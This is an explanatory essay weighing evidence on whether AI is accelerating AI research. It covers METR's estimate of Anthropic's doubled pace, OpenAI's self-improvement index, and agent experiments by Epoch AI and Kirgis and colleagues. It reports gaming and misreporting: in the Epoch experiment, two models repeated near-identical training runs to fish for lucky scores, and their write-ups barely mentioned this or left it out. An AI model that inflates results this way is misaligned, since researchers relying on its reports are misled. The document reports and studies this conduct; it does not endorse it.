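The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much faster research has become. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time in a project. If AI reduced that time to zero, the project would take 60% as long, making it 1.67 times as fast. But if checking the AI's code took half as long as writing code used to, the project would be only 1.25 times as fast.

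In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise, according to ABC News. This figure is more relevant to recursion than a count of AI-written code, but it still measures who does the work, not how much better the resulting models are.

Asking employees also has problems. In a February report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its model could not automate research. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

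GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 57.9% on OpenAI's self-improvement index, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The tasks include finding faults in research systems, improving training methods, running experiments and helping to improve another model. But Huxiu reports that OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. We therefore can't tell whether the 16-point rise reflects broad progress or a large gain on a few heavily weighted tasks. The score also doesn't show how close OpenAI is to recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

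OpenAI also said that Sol had helped with the post-training of Luna, a smaller model in the same family, and saved researchers several weeks. Post-training covers the stages after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Luna is less capable than Sol, so this example doesn't show that Sol could produce a model better than itself.

### METR's estimate of a doubled pace

In November 2026, METR published an outside estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

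The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations: the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

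*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that is right and the contributions add up, AI help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. Using the lower estimate, in which the overall pace rose to 1.4 times the earlier rate, AI help alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times.

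Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted evidence could therefore make the case stronger than the public figures do, but it isn't conclusive.

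METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speedup factor of 1.97. Anthropic's own central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

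If METR's estimate is about right, AI is already speeding up the development of better AI. This would be recursive improvement in the broad sense, and it involves changes to leading models, not only to the code around them. But comparing two periods can't show whether the pace will keep rising. AI could have doubled the pace once, with progress then continuing steadily at the new rate, or each new model could raise it further, for example to three and then four times the original rate. Distinguishing these possibilities would require measurements over several generations of models that account for changes in staff, computing power and the difficulty of further progress.

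### What agents achieve by themselves

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a research discovery without human help. The team asked models to invent a new method for the later stages of training, then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

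Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain over a strong existing baseline, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for this, the figure is 15%. Sol's method seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve on the baseline.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and choosing those that scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. A researcher who relied on either write-up could have built the next experiment on a method that didn't work.

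Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the human method in their training data. Astra got the highest score by partly recreating it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully solved the task. This suggests that carrying out ideas is difficult, as well as having them. However, this is only one task, and Owen and Bye say that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

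In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents even less specific goals. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each one. Those papers' authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

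The agent did all the engineering without help, but its papers received overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers, then rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. It abandoned its most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half its budget for model use. AI reviewers identified many of the same problems as the human graders, but the agent responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach.

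The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents fail. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

### What each side infers

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who expects rapid acceleration, sees METR's report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Mowshowitz points out that the public figures alone could suggest a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate, but that unreleased models make this explanation less plausible. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge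 how thoroughly METR ruled them out.

Owen and Bye conclude from their experiment that AI is far from automating AI research. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that current agents can do the engineering but struggle with other critical parts of research, such as judging whether a question has been answered.

These conclusions can both be right about the present. METR studied a company where people choose directions and check results, while the other two experiments removed most of that help. An agent that can't run a good research project alone may still save a researcher weeks of programming. METR's data also covered unreleased Anthropic models, which may be better at research than the models in the other experiments.

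The disagreement is mainly about how long people will remain necessary. If a tenth of the work still needs people and goes no faster than before, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. If that share falls to 1%, the limit rises to 100 times. Mowshowitz expects AI to take over more of the work soon. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues found parts of the work that agents still did badly in mid-2026, but two small studies can't show how quickly agents will learn to do them.

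### How much training data models write for themselves

None of this evidence measures how much leading models learn from data they generated themselves. The 80% figure is a share of Anthropic's code, the 26% figure is a share of research work, OpenAI's index is a test score, and METR's estimate is a rate of progress. Any of these measures could rise while the share of model-written training data stayed the same or fell.

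Little detail is public about Sol's part in Luna's post-training. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page system card doesn't mention it, so readers can't tell from the card whether Sol wrote training examples, chose existing ones, adjusted the settings or repaired the software. Luna's training was partly distillation if Sol wrote the examples, but Luna may have learned nothing from Sol's text if Sol only repaired the software.

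The K2 Team at least published how much synthetic text it produced for pretraining. To measure self-training, a developer would also have to report which model wrote each part of the text, what source material it used and what checked the result. The developer would then have to train a comparison model without the self-generated text to find out how much that text contributed.
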